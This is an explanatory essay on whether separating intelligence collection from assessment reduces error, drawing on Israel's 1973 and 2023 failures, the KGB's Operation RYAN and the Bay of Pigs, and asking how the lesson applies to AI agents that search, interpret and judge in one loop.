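# Separating collection from judgment when AI systems assess threats

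## What are collection, analysis and assessment, and who does each?

Governments use the word "intelligence" to mean information about threats to a country and its interests that officials gather, interpret and pass to someone who has to decide what to do. The work divides into three roles. Collection means choosing what to look for and gathering it from intercepted messages, satellite images, human agents, official records or open sources such as newspapers. Analysis means working out what the collected material shows and how reliable it is. Assessment is the judgment given to the decision-maker about what the threat is, how likely it is, and how sure the assessor is.

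Most large states divide the three roles among several organisations, though rarely as cleanly as the definitions suggest. The argument for separating them is that when one body controls all three (an arrangement with "joined roles"), a mistake in collection can reach the decision-maker before anyone outside that body has looked at it. This now matters beyond intelligence agencies, because a single AI program can search for material, interpret it and write the judgment in one run.

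### A suspicious cargo

An invented case shows where one role ends and the next begins. A signals agency monitoring telephone calls at a foreign port hears a freight agent tell a buyer that forty drums "for the farm" will sail on Thursday. A satellite photographs dockers loading blue drums onto a freighter. An informant on the quay reports that the drums hold a chemical used in dye works and in making a blister agent. All of this is collection, and so was the decision some months earlier to listen to that port rather than another.

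An analyst then compares the evidence. The freight agent has shipped goods for a weapons programme before, and the company on the shipping papers owns no dye works. The photograph proves that drums went aboard but can't show what is in them. When his handler presses him, the informant admits that he heard about the contents from the freight agent, whose calls the signals agency intercepted. The informant's report and the intercepted calls seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the freight agent.

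The assessor has to draw conclusions that go beyond the available evidence. The assessor might warn the minister that the cargo is probably meant for a weapons programme, that confidence is low because everything known about the contents comes from one man, and that the ship docks in six days. The minister can have the ship stopped, ask an ally to inspect it, or wait. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw. It says assessment adds the "so what?" and gives an understanding of the whole picture even when some pieces are missing.

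Nobody knows who paid for the drums, so the assessor also asks for bank records and a watch on the port of arrival. Intelligence services call such an instruction tasking, and it turns the three roles into a loop. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes the same loop: analysts turn gaps into requirements for further collection, and a finished report can prompt new questions from its readers, which start the cycle again.

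The loop is useful, but it also lets a mistaken assessment distort later collection. Suppose the assessor had wrongly judged the drums harmless. Nobody would have asked for the bank records, no further reports would have come in, and after a few weeks the lack of reports would have seemed to support the original judgment.

### Raw reports and finished ones

Collectors hand over raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly. It usually goes through some processing before analysis, such as decoding, translation or image enhancement. This processing often involves a little analysis of its own, as when a translator takes "the farm" literally or guesses that it is a code word.

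The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* distinguishes reports that draw on one type of collection from those that draw on every type available. These are usually called single-source and all-source reports. "Single-source" is a slightly misleading label because it refers to the type of collection, not the number of informants. A signals report might rest on hundreds of intercepts and still be single-source. In the cargo case, the transcript, the photograph and the informant's story would each go out as a single-source report. Only the all-source analyst, who sees all three, can notice that the transcript and the informant's story trace back to the same man.

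A finished intelligence report combines the evidence with a judgment about what it means. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief. Decision-makers also receive reports that have not been through assessment. In Britain, the foreign spy service sends its own reports to officials in the ministries and the prime minister's office, so a minister's staff may read the informant's claim about the drums before any assessor has evaluated it.

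The United States and Britain use these terms differently. One official description of the American intelligence cycle lists six steps (planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation) and another lists five, but neither makes assessment a separate step. American analysts write the judgments themselves, as part of analysis. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) reports that British officials regard assessment as a function of government, not specifically of intelligence.

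### The United States: specialists, and one agency that does both

The American intelligence system grew out of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. President Truman and many of his aides believed that commanders and departments could have blunted the attack if they had coordinated their actions and shared what they knew. Warner (2001) describes their response in *Central Intelligence*, a history from the CIA's history staff. In 1946 the White House gave the small, new Central Intelligence Group the job of evaluating intelligence from every part of the government. It also gave the group what remained of the wartime espionage service, which brought evaluation and espionage together, in Warner's words, "almost by accident".

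Congress made the arrangement permanent in the National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency. The CIA was to stand outside the policymaking departments so that it could better "correlate and evaluate" intelligence. It was also to perform "services of common concern", which in practice meant espionage. So from the start, the agency set up to judge other agencies' intelligence also collected its own. Its spies and analysts work in separate directorates but answer to the same director.

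Congress, however, let the armed services and civilian departments keep their own intelligence offices, which the CIA could coordinate but not control. Warner thinks this arrangement guaranteed friction and duplicated effort but also fostered a potentially healthy competition of views.

The US intelligence community now has 18 members, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sorts by task. Some mainly collect intelligence. The National Security Agency intercepts signals, and the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates satellites whose output supports other agencies' reports. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both collect and analyse. The State Department, the Treasury and others have intelligence offices that serve their own departments. An American president can therefore hear from several sets of analysts, some of whom run no spies or satellites,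 but the largest agencies combine collection and analysis.

A 2004 law gave a Director of National Intelligence the task of coordinating this work. The office's acting head announced a 30 percent staff cut in July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, reportedly wants to return the office to its traditional functions, including coordinating the 18 agencies (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*).

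### Britain: collectors on one side, a committee on the other

Britain separates collection from analysis and assessment more sharply. MI5 collects intelligence at home, MI6 (also called the Secret Intelligence Service, or SIS) collects it abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists these three agencies apart from the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Davies notes that SIS has no analytical function of its own beyond its part in the collective assessment. Defence Intelligence, in the Ministry of Defence, is the main exception because it is chiefly a body of analysts but also manages some collection.

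The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the national assessments. Senior officials from across government, including the heads of the collecting agencies, then review and endorse the drafts in the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The collecting agencies therefore do not write the assessments, but their heads help approve them.

The formal role of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) has also included helping to set requirements and priorities for the agencies that collect intelligence. The Independent Surveillance Review, a British inquiry into surveillance powers, described how this worked at the time. Departments stated what they needed to know, and officials turned these needs into detailed questions with a three-year outlook, which they reviewed annually. If something unforeseen happened, such as the Arab Spring, the JIC chair could order a "Temporary Intelligence Watch"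 mid-year. The chair now also heads the Joint Intelligence Organisation. If the old procedure still holds, the official responsible for writing assessments can also redirect the collectors, and the British separation is less complete than it looks on an organisation chart.

SIS also separated collection from checking internally, but it gradually lost that separation. For most of the service's existence, Davies writes, a "Production" side ran agents while a "Requirements" side told it what to look for, checked its reports and sent them to readers. The two sides had roughly equal influence on the board. In 1979, after years of tight budgets, SIS put both under one director. Cuts after the Cold War eliminated a quarter of the staff and 40 percent of senior posts, and Requirements staff ended up working for the managers who ran the operations.

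Each step had a reason. Checkers who sat close to operations knew the agents better and were more alert to fabrication. But a case officer grows loyal to an agent and may come to think too well of him. One former officer told Davies that the checkers' job was to "ensure that goats remain goats". Davies, who had studied the service during the 1990s, admits that he and the people involved overlooked the effect on quality control at the time. He later attributed part of the British failure over Iraq's weapons to that effect.

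### Kent's line runs somewhere else

Another familiar separation is between intelligence and policy. It is most closely associated with Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had led research in the wartime intelligence service and whose 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* shaped how the CIA saw itself. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* sums up Kent's model as a strict division between thinkers and doers.

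Kent was thinking of what happened after the war, when the State Department took over the research staff and scattered it among its policy bureaus, where the researchers worked directly for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good administration could cure most of the resulting troubles, such as bosses who wasted analysts' time on trivia, but not the pull on analysts to reach the conclusions their bosses wanted. Kent wanted analysts to have their own institution and to work hard at getting guidance from policymakers. He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close, but he still opposed letting policymakers absorb the analysts.

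Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a CIA research branch, reviewed the book that year and disliked most of it. He complained that Kent's analysts would treat the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read. He argued that a statesman wants to know which factors will decide whether, for example, General de Gaulle comes to power, and which of them outsiders can influence. Kendall also thought it absurd to exclude the United States from the research, since American policy was one of the causes of events abroad. Both objections are serious, and the second still applies, because an analyst who is not allowed to consider what the government could do differently will leave out part of the explanation. Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall ever had much of a debate.

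This debate is about how close the people who assess intelligence should be to the people who make policy. It leaves open whether those who assess intelligence should also collect it. An organization can have one separation without the other. The CIA is outside the policy departments, as Kent wanted, but does both collection and analysis. The JIC includes both policy departments and intelligence chiefs, but relies on collectors who do not write the assessment. Kent's rule guards against analysts slanting their judgments to please policymakers. Separating collection from assessment is supposed to guard against honest mistakes that nobody else is in a position to catch.

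### When checks fail together

In the cargo case, the minister would feel safer knowing that a listener, an informant, an analyst and an assessor had all looked at the matter. How much protection they add depends on whether they tend to go wrong on the same cases. If their errors are independent, all four are unlikely to misread the same ship. But if they all rely on the freight agent, or all learned what a weapons shipment looks like from the same past case, then when one misreads a ship, the others probably will too. This is called correlated failure: several checks fail on the same case more often than they would if their errors were independent.

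Combining collection, analysis and assessment in one body is an obvious possible cause of intelligence failures, because the same habits and prevailing view can shape all three. Critics most often cite Israel, where a single military directorate has long led in all three roles. But separate agencies can also fail together if they share a source or an assumption, so formally dividing the roles does not prove that the agencies are independent.

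### How one program can do all three

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing by having it predict the next word or part of a word and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. They then train it further to give useful answers. The model can summarise a shipping record, translate a telephone call or draft a warning. Its output depends on its internal numbers and on the text it is given. The output does not automatically mark which parts came from a document and which the model supplied.

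In retrieval, before the model answers, search software picks the passages from a collection of documents that best match the question, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, and adds them to the model's input. If the search misses a passage, the model can use the facts in it only if it learned them in training.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model can output a command, such as a search of a ship register. Software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command, repeating until it gives a final answer. If someone asks the agent whether the freighter is a threat, its choice of searches is collection, its reading of the results is analysis, and its final answer is an assessment. Tasking happens at every turn of the loop. If the agent concludes early that "the farm" is a literal farm, that conclusion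 stays in its input and can shape each later search.

An AI system that does collection, analysis and assessment clearly resembles an agency that combines those roles, but the resemblance does not settle much. A program has no career to protect, and an operator can run it again for very little money, though the second run may well repeat the first one's mistake. The first question is whether separating the roles reduces error in institutions, and the second is whether the answer carries over to such AI systems.

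## What went wrong in Israel in 1973 and 2023?

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Israel's leaders had concluded only that morning that war was coming, and they expected it four hours later than it came. The army recovered and had the upper hand when the fighting ended eighteen days later, but Israel lost 2,689 people, according to the IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel in an attack that killed more than 1,200 people.

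Before both attacks, Israeli intelligence had a good deal of evidence and misread it. The 1973 failure supports the case for separating collection from assessment, because one directorate ran much of the collection and had a monopoly on assessment. The 2023 failure offers weaker support, because by then several Israeli bodies assessed intelligence and none warned in time.

### Who controlled what in 1973

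Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, ran the signals intelligence unit (then Unit 848, now Unit 8200). The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad, including Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Nasser. Aman had the country's only intelligence research department, so it also interpreted the reports from the Mossad's agents. The official inquiry into the 1973 war, led by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, established that only Aman's evaluation reached the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet, and called the effects of this system "grave" (Agranat Commission, 1974). In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, the historian Avi Shlaim (1976) found no parallel for such a monopoly in any major Western power or in the leading Communist ones.

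Israel also depended on warning more than most countries do. It could not afford a large standing army, so its defence rested on reservists it had to call up before an attack. Aman's director, Major General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he would give notice in time for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission saw no grounds for such an absolute promise. But the army had believed it, and had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with its regular forces alone if the research department was wrong.

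### "Low probability"

Aman's theory, which Israelis call "the conception", was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable its main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Since Egypt had not acquired the aircraft to do this, Aman concluded that there would be no war.

This was a fair account of Egyptian thinking until about 1972. President Sadat then settled on a smaller war that did not require the aircraft. His army would cross the Suez Canal, take a limited strip of Sinai under the cover of air-defence missiles, and so force a negotiation. Shlaim calls this "behavioral surprise", the political scientist Klaus Knorr's term for when an opponent acts against expectations that were once realistic but are now out of date. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune goes further in Aman's defence, arguing that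 the conception was an ordinary working assumption that every assessor has to make. That seems right about how the conception began, but it became a problem when Aman stopped counting new evidence against it.

In 1973, Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal in unprecedented numbers, and researchers at Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, took this for another exercise. They read the Syrian build-up as defensive. Both enemies encouraged these mistakes. Syria dug in its tanks as though it expected an Israeli raid, and the Arab side planted a newspaper story about Soviet equipment rotting beside the canal. On 3 October, Aman's head of research, Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, told a meeting called by Prime Minister Golda Meir that a joint attack did not seem likely. Nobody in the room disagreed, according to the translated extracts of the commission's findings in *Israel: What Went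 Wrong on October 6?* (1974).

On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out. This shook Aman's confidence, but its summary on 5 October still put the probability of war at "low", and that of one form of attack at "lower than low". By then five of the six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria in the research department thought war certain or highly likely. The disagreement stayed inside the department, and Aman's readers saw only the director's view.

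A warning from a collector that Aman did not control finally changed the assessment. Marwan met the Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that war was about to begin. Zeira telephoned the defence minister and the chief of staff at about four on Saturday morning. He later testified that he had treated the message as highly valuable even though the agent had a record of false alarms. Having a separate collector was therefore useful, and it might have been more useful if the Mossad had also had its own analysts to argue about what its reports meant.

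### The devices that were switched off

Israel had planted listening equipment on the Egyptian side of the canal. How it worked remains classified, but it apparently consisted of battery-powered taps on telephone and cable lines. In May 1973, when many in Aman thought war was near, the taps helped show that an Egyptian mobilisation was a drill. After that, senior officials counted on them for at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack. That summer the Egyptians seem to have found some other Israeli equipment. Aman began to ration its use of the taps for fear of losing them, and only Zeira could order them switched on.

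In the week before the war, Menachem Digli, who headed Aman's collection department, asked Zeira two or three times a day to turn on the special devices, and Zeira refused. He told the commission, according to transcripts reported in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, "My criterion for turning them on was a situation of uncertainty." For most of that week he had "no doubt" that he was watching an exercise, and he could not justify the risk of exposure that came with using the devices.

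This is a reasonable rule for a scarce resource, but it delays collection until the assessor doubts the assessment, even though collection is largely meant to raise such doubts. Because one man controlled both collection and assessment, his certainty was enough to stop the evidence from being gathered.

His superiors believed the devices were on. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the commission that he had been absolutely certain of it, and that this was largely why he had been confident Egypt could not plan a war unnoticed. On the Friday morning he asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered that it was totally quiet. The chief of staff, David Elazar, said after the war that he had taken silence from such a source to mean everything was all right. Silence had misled the assessor in the cargo case too, but it was more persuasive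 here because the leaders thought somebody was listening.

In interviews for Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, people who were close to the matter still disagree about nearly all of it. Zeira says he has a document proving that the devices ran for more than nine hours from Thursday night and picked up nothing of value, and the historian Yigal Kipnis supports him. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit responsible for the equipment, says this was only a technical check. Noam Shapira, who handled signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks the devices would have changed nothing, because there was enough evidence without them and the conception would have survived it. Kipnis adds that the Egyptian order to turn the exercise into an attack was given at the last minute, in paper envelopes delivered by hand.

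They may well be right about what the taps would have caught, but that matters less to the case than they suggest. Even on Zeira's account, the devices were off for most of the week, and he confirmed that he had refused Digli's request without consulting Elazar. Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) treats the leaders' false belief as the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to call up the reserves. Bar-Joseph also thinks Zeira misled them deliberately, a question Raz reopens in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*. The danger would have been much the same if Zeira had merely never thought to correct them.

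Separate roles might have prevented this. Digli wanted the devices on and said he "had not the slightest doubt" about it, so if the decision had been his, they would probably have run from early in the week. A different collector might have been as protective of them as Zeira was, but an independent collection chief who reported directly to Dayan could at least have told him that the devices were off.

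The United States divided the roles much more strictly than Israel, where the assessor kept the collector's equipment switched off, but it did no better at predicting the same war. An intern at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, concluded in September 1973 that war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. They could not report this conclusion because the agency's rules barred it from producing finished intelligence. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* describes how she briefed the CIA on 4 October and met with scepticism.

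### What the Agranat Commission concluded

The government appointed the commission in November 1973. Its members were Agranat, another Supreme Court justice, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff, including Yigael Yadin. In its interim report of April 1974, the commission held Zeira and Shalev primarily responsible for the mistaken evaluations and gave three causes: "obdurate adherence" to the conception, Zeira's promise of warning, which he could not keep, and the misreading of numerous warnings in the last days before the war. It recommended removing both men and also Elazar, who it said should have asked for a partial call-up on the information he already had. It found that Dayan had behaved reasonably in relying on his advisers, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning.

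On structure, the commission decided that concentrating evaluation in one organisation under one authority had "played a major role" in the failure. It proposed five changes:

- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, with a small staff able to make an independent evaluation from all the agencies' material
- a stronger and more independent research department in the Foreign Ministry
- clear rules for passing raw intelligence from the collecting agencies to the various research staffs and to ministers
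- an Aman research department that concentrated on military questions, brought in some civilians, and let conflicting views reach its readers
- an evaluation unit inside the Mossad

None of these changes would have taken signals collection away from Aman. The commission objected to Aman being the only assessor, and much less to its collecting and assessing under one director, even though it had heard the testimony about the devices. The rule on raw material comes closest to addressing the second problem, since it would have let researchers outside Aman see what Aman's own researchers had seen, though not decide what to collect.

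Israel decided that its intelligence had been too centralised. Amir Oren points out in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* that the Americans drew the opposite lesson from Pearl Harbor, that their intelligence was too scattered. Each country blamed the arrangement it had, which is some reason not to read too much into either verdict.

### Was the structure really to blame?

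Oren is among those who think the commission got it wrong. In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022), he argues that the commission's members sacrificed the generals to protect the politicians, and that blaming Aman's monopoly helped them do this. If Meir and Dayan had relied wholly on Aman's mistaken assessment, they were not to blame for the mistake. Yadin had also proposed breaking up the monopoly in a 1963 report, which the government ignored, and his seat on the commission gave him a second chance to push for it.

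The politicians had information of their own. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan met Meir and warned her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. In Oren's account, she and Dayan thought that acting on such signs would do more harm than waiting, with an election a few weeks away, and were confident that the army could repel an invasion in any case. If they had feared the worst, they would not have needed the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry to tell them that the risk of war was "medium" rather than "low". Kipnis, similarly, gives more weight to Dayan's belief that Sadat would let secret diplomacy run its course before going to war.

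This is a strong argument against treating the monopoly as the whole cause, but it doesn't rule out the devices as a contributing cause. Dayan, Elazar and a cabinet minister, Israel Galili, all told the commission that they had counted on them. They had good reason to shift the blame onto Zeira, but he did not claim to have told Dayan or Elazar that the devices were off. Leaders who were already inclined to wait had another reason to do so because they were relying on devices that were not running.

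Shlaim, who had only the first interim report to go on, took a position between the two. He agreed that the monopoly was "largely responsible" for dogmatic and uniform estimates, but he also thought the commission had judged with hindsight, picking out the signals that proved true and passing over the many that had pointed the other way. He thought the causes were as much psychological as institutional, because people notice what fits their theory, and an organisation with a theory sends its staff to look for facts that bear on it, promotes those who find them, and so receives more such facts.

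Shlaim's remedies are mostly habits of thought. Assessors should write down their assumptions so that contradictions are easier to see, be suspicious when several logically unconnected beliefs all support one conclusion, and try more than one hypothesis on the same evidence. He accepted the commission's institutional proposals, with the reservation that the prime minister's adviser might become a new bottleneck. Walt Rostow, as President Johnson's assistant, had used such a position to keep dissenting experts on Vietnam away from the White House. Shlaim did not think any reform would eliminate surprise. The United States already had several agencies making assessments at the time of its failures over Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962, both of which he used as comparisons.

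### Fifty years of reform

Some of the changes took hold. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry built up research staffs, and Oren credits the reform with bringing new talent into both. Aman set up an internal devil's advocate unit, but Aman remained what officials call the "national estimator", the body whose judgment the government hears first and trusts most.

Jonathan Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, a policy brief for the Hoover Institution, concludes that most of the commission's recommendations did not take hold in the long term. He cites Zamir, who blamed Aman's resistance and the politics of 1974, when two senior ministers did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter was worth a quarrel.

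Later inquiries returned to the problem. After the Iraq war, a parliamentary committee examined the whole intelligence system. Its report, the Knesset's *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004), records that Aman's director still claimed overall responsibility for both the country's collection priorities and the national assessment. The committee said Aman was not entitled to this role and proposed giving political and strategic intelligence to the Mossad. Another committee wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence staff. In 2007 the commission on the Second Lebanon War asked only that Aman do the job better while no other body was available to do it.

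The parliamentary committee also found an early sign that a second assessor might not be enough. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Aman and the Mossad both judged it almost certain that Saddam Hussein still had some chemical and biological weapons. Searchers had found none by the time the committee reported.

### October 2023

By 2023 Aman shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, though not necessarily on equal terms. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry also had their own research staffs. Nearly everyone believed that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza above all else, feared Israeli retaliation, and wanted quiet. Roll traces much of this belief to the political leadership, which had based its Palestinian policy on it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) likewise places the intelligence failure in the context of the worldview and priorities of the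 politicians the services advised.

The contrary evidence was more direct in 2023 than in 1973, when Aman had to infer Egypt's intentions from troop movements. More than a year before the 2023 attack, Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's own plan for a mass assault. The document ran to about forty pages and described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and gunmen crossing through the fence. Officers treated the plan as an aspiration because they judged that Hamas was not capable of carrying it out. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel in the division guarding Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

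Parts of the military's internal review came out in February 2025. According to Roll's summary, Aman's officers misread the signs of preparation because they believed Hamas was deterred, and nobody used the contradicting evidence to test that belief, even in the last hours before the attack. The review also described limited intelligence collection on Gaza. For years Israel had devoted more intelligence resources to Lebanon and Iran. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's southern command complained that Unit 8200 was directing too little effort at Gaza, but the shortfall was not corrected. Shin Bet published part of its own review in March 2025 and acknowledged similar deficiencies.

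Before the 2023 attack, assessment influenced tasking gradually, without one official repeatedly refusing requests as Zeira had in 1973. Officials judged Hamas a minor danger, so collectors had less reason to watch it and gathered less that might have changed the officials' minds. Moving Unit 8200 out of Aman probably would not have broken this cycle. Roll says the low priority reflected beliefs held throughout government, and a separate collector taking its priorities from the same government would probably have focused on the north too.

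Israelis still remembered the failure of 1973 in 2023. The Israeli press covered the anniversary widely that autumn, and two weeks before the attack the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to his staff that the same error could recur, as Shmuel Bar recounts for the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

The additional assessors did not help because their failures were correlated. They shared an assumption with one another and with the ministers they served, and both Aman and Shin Bet had little collection on Gaza to work from. Israel also had no equivalent of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to compare their assessments. In 2023, dissent came from too low in the hierarchy. The head of the Mossad had taken the possibility of war seriously for months in 1973, but Roll finds no senior figure in 2023 who thought differently about Hamas. For this and other reasons, he considers the later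 failure more severe in some respects.

This account rests largely on reviews that the failed organisations carried out on themselves and published in part. The reviews are good evidence of what those organisations admit, but weaker evidence about the politicians, whom a military review has no authority to judge.

### Proposals and a missing inquiry

The reformers of 2025 and 2026 disagree about which part of the system to separate. In *Principles and Reforms for Israel's Intelligence Community*, Roi Tamir (2026) calls for a civilian body outside the military to handle political and strategic assessment, and a law defining each agency's responsibilities. He argues that the services rely too heavily on advanced technology and have neglected older kinds of collection, and he would require a balance among sources. His plan goes further than the Agranat proposals because it covers both what Israel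 collects and who interprets it.

A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, proposes keeping the existing assessors and adding an independent oversight body outside the defence establishment. It would answer to the prime minister, the defence minister and parliament, and would have unrestricted access to every agency's raw data. The writer argues that reviewers who see only finished summaries depend on the choices of the people who wrote them. Such a body might have drawn attention to the captured plan that had been left on file, but it could not have read intercepts that nobody had collected. The writer places the failure of 2023 at the assessment stage and says little about this gap in collection.

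Others want Israel to depend less on intelligence. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, argues that Israel must be able to win even when warning fails, and Tamir also wants the army to prepare for what an enemy can do, regardless of what anyone thinks it intends. Such preparation would at least have given the generals of 1973 a fallback. Roll thinks it is too early to give up on strategic warning. He calls for a commission to examine the question properly, including the links between collection and analysis, but does not call for replacing Aman as national estimator.

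Israel has not yet set up an independent state inquiry into the October 7 attack. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister at the time, resisted one and wanted politicians to choose the members. The dispute was still unresolved on the third anniversary of the attack (Yonatan, 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). In July 2026, Netanyahu's coalition passed a bill for its own version of the inquiry in a first reading, which delayed any inquiry by at least another six months (Ettinger, 2026, *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed*).

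The election that October changed the balance in parliament. Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, is trying to form a government, and his party introduced a bill for a state commission that would also investigate Netanyahu's own part in the events, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill passed a preliminary reading on 25 November by 65 votes to 50 and has three more readings to go. The commission would have five members and would have to publish an interim report within a year of being established, whereas the Agranat Commission published its own within six months of the 1973 war.

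## Did other intelligence services fail in the same way?

Israel's record is not enough to establish whether combining collection and judgment causes intelligence failures, because both surprises involved one country and largely one directorate. Three cases from elsewhere had different structures. In the Soviet KGB of the early 1980s, the officials who had formed a theory also told the collectors what to look for. The CIA had a directorate of analysts in 1961, but the officers planning the Bay of Pigs landing judged its prospects without them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States had divided the roles among more than a dozen organisations and still got the main questions wrong.

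### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and its military counterpart, the GRU, were to watch for the preparations in an operation named RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The collection therefore started from a judgment already made. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, traces part of the Soviet fear of attack to memories of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941.

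KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad lists of signs of a coming attack to report. The London station's list included lit windows at the Ministry of Defence after hours, the movements of senior officials, and the price of donated blood, although British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later published the instructions. By his account, he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

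An intelligence service can sensibly keep a list of warning signs, but RYAN had nobody with the standing to argue that the signs might mean nothing. The KGB's analysts had little influence, and its chiefs largely interpreted the reports themselves. Andropov, who had ordered the search, became the most important reader of its reports when he became the Soviet leader in November 1982.

American agencies may have made matters worse. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, quotes the FBI on double agents, whom the Soviets believed to be working for them. Some of the material American agencies gave these agents to pass on could be read as evidence of plans for a first strike.

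### The KGB's computer model

The board also described an early automated threat assessment, a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that it could no longer evaluate the balance of power without one. The model's database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

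The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts believed the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 percent, but would have preferred 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the figure was 45. A partly blacked-out sentence in the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the figure falling below 40 percent, but the board found no sign that anyone had linked the model to military plans.

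The model estimated relative strength, not an enemy's intentions. KGB analysts inferred intentions from strength by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained a decisive lead. Under that assumption, a slump in the Soviet economy would raise the apparent danger of an American attack even if American intentions had not changed. The assumption was also easy to overlook because the Politburo received monthly reports based on the model's figures.

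The board suspected that the figures impressed Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much the figures influenced decisions. It also had not seen the individual data items. The model is therefore a good example of how an assumption can get into a calculation, but weak evidence that the calculation brought anyone closer to war.

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. In their 1984 estimates, American analysts dismissed the Soviet warnings as propaganda. The board thought the fear was genuine and the danger considerable, especially during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, when Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that fought for twelve years to get the review released, agrees with the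 board. If the leaders were partly pretending, RYAN is better evidence of stations pleasing their headquarters than of a mistaken national judgment.

If the board was right, the Americans misjudged the same events from the other side, even though they had separated collection from judgment. The FBI noticed in 1982 that Soviet spies were making greater efforts to learn American war plans, but the information never reached the analysts who wrote the national estimates. Those analysts knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions, yet they wrote confidently about its intentions and explained away the facts that did not fit. The board wanted future estimates to set out each plausible interpretation with two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it.

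### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200.

The success of the Bay of Pigs plan depended on how strong Castro's army was and whether Cubans would turn against him. The CIA had analysts who studied such questions, but Richard Bissell, the head of covert operations, kept them out to protect the secret. Robert Amory, who ran the analytical directorate, never received an official briefing on the plan. Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked whether his staff could study the idea, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused for the same reason.

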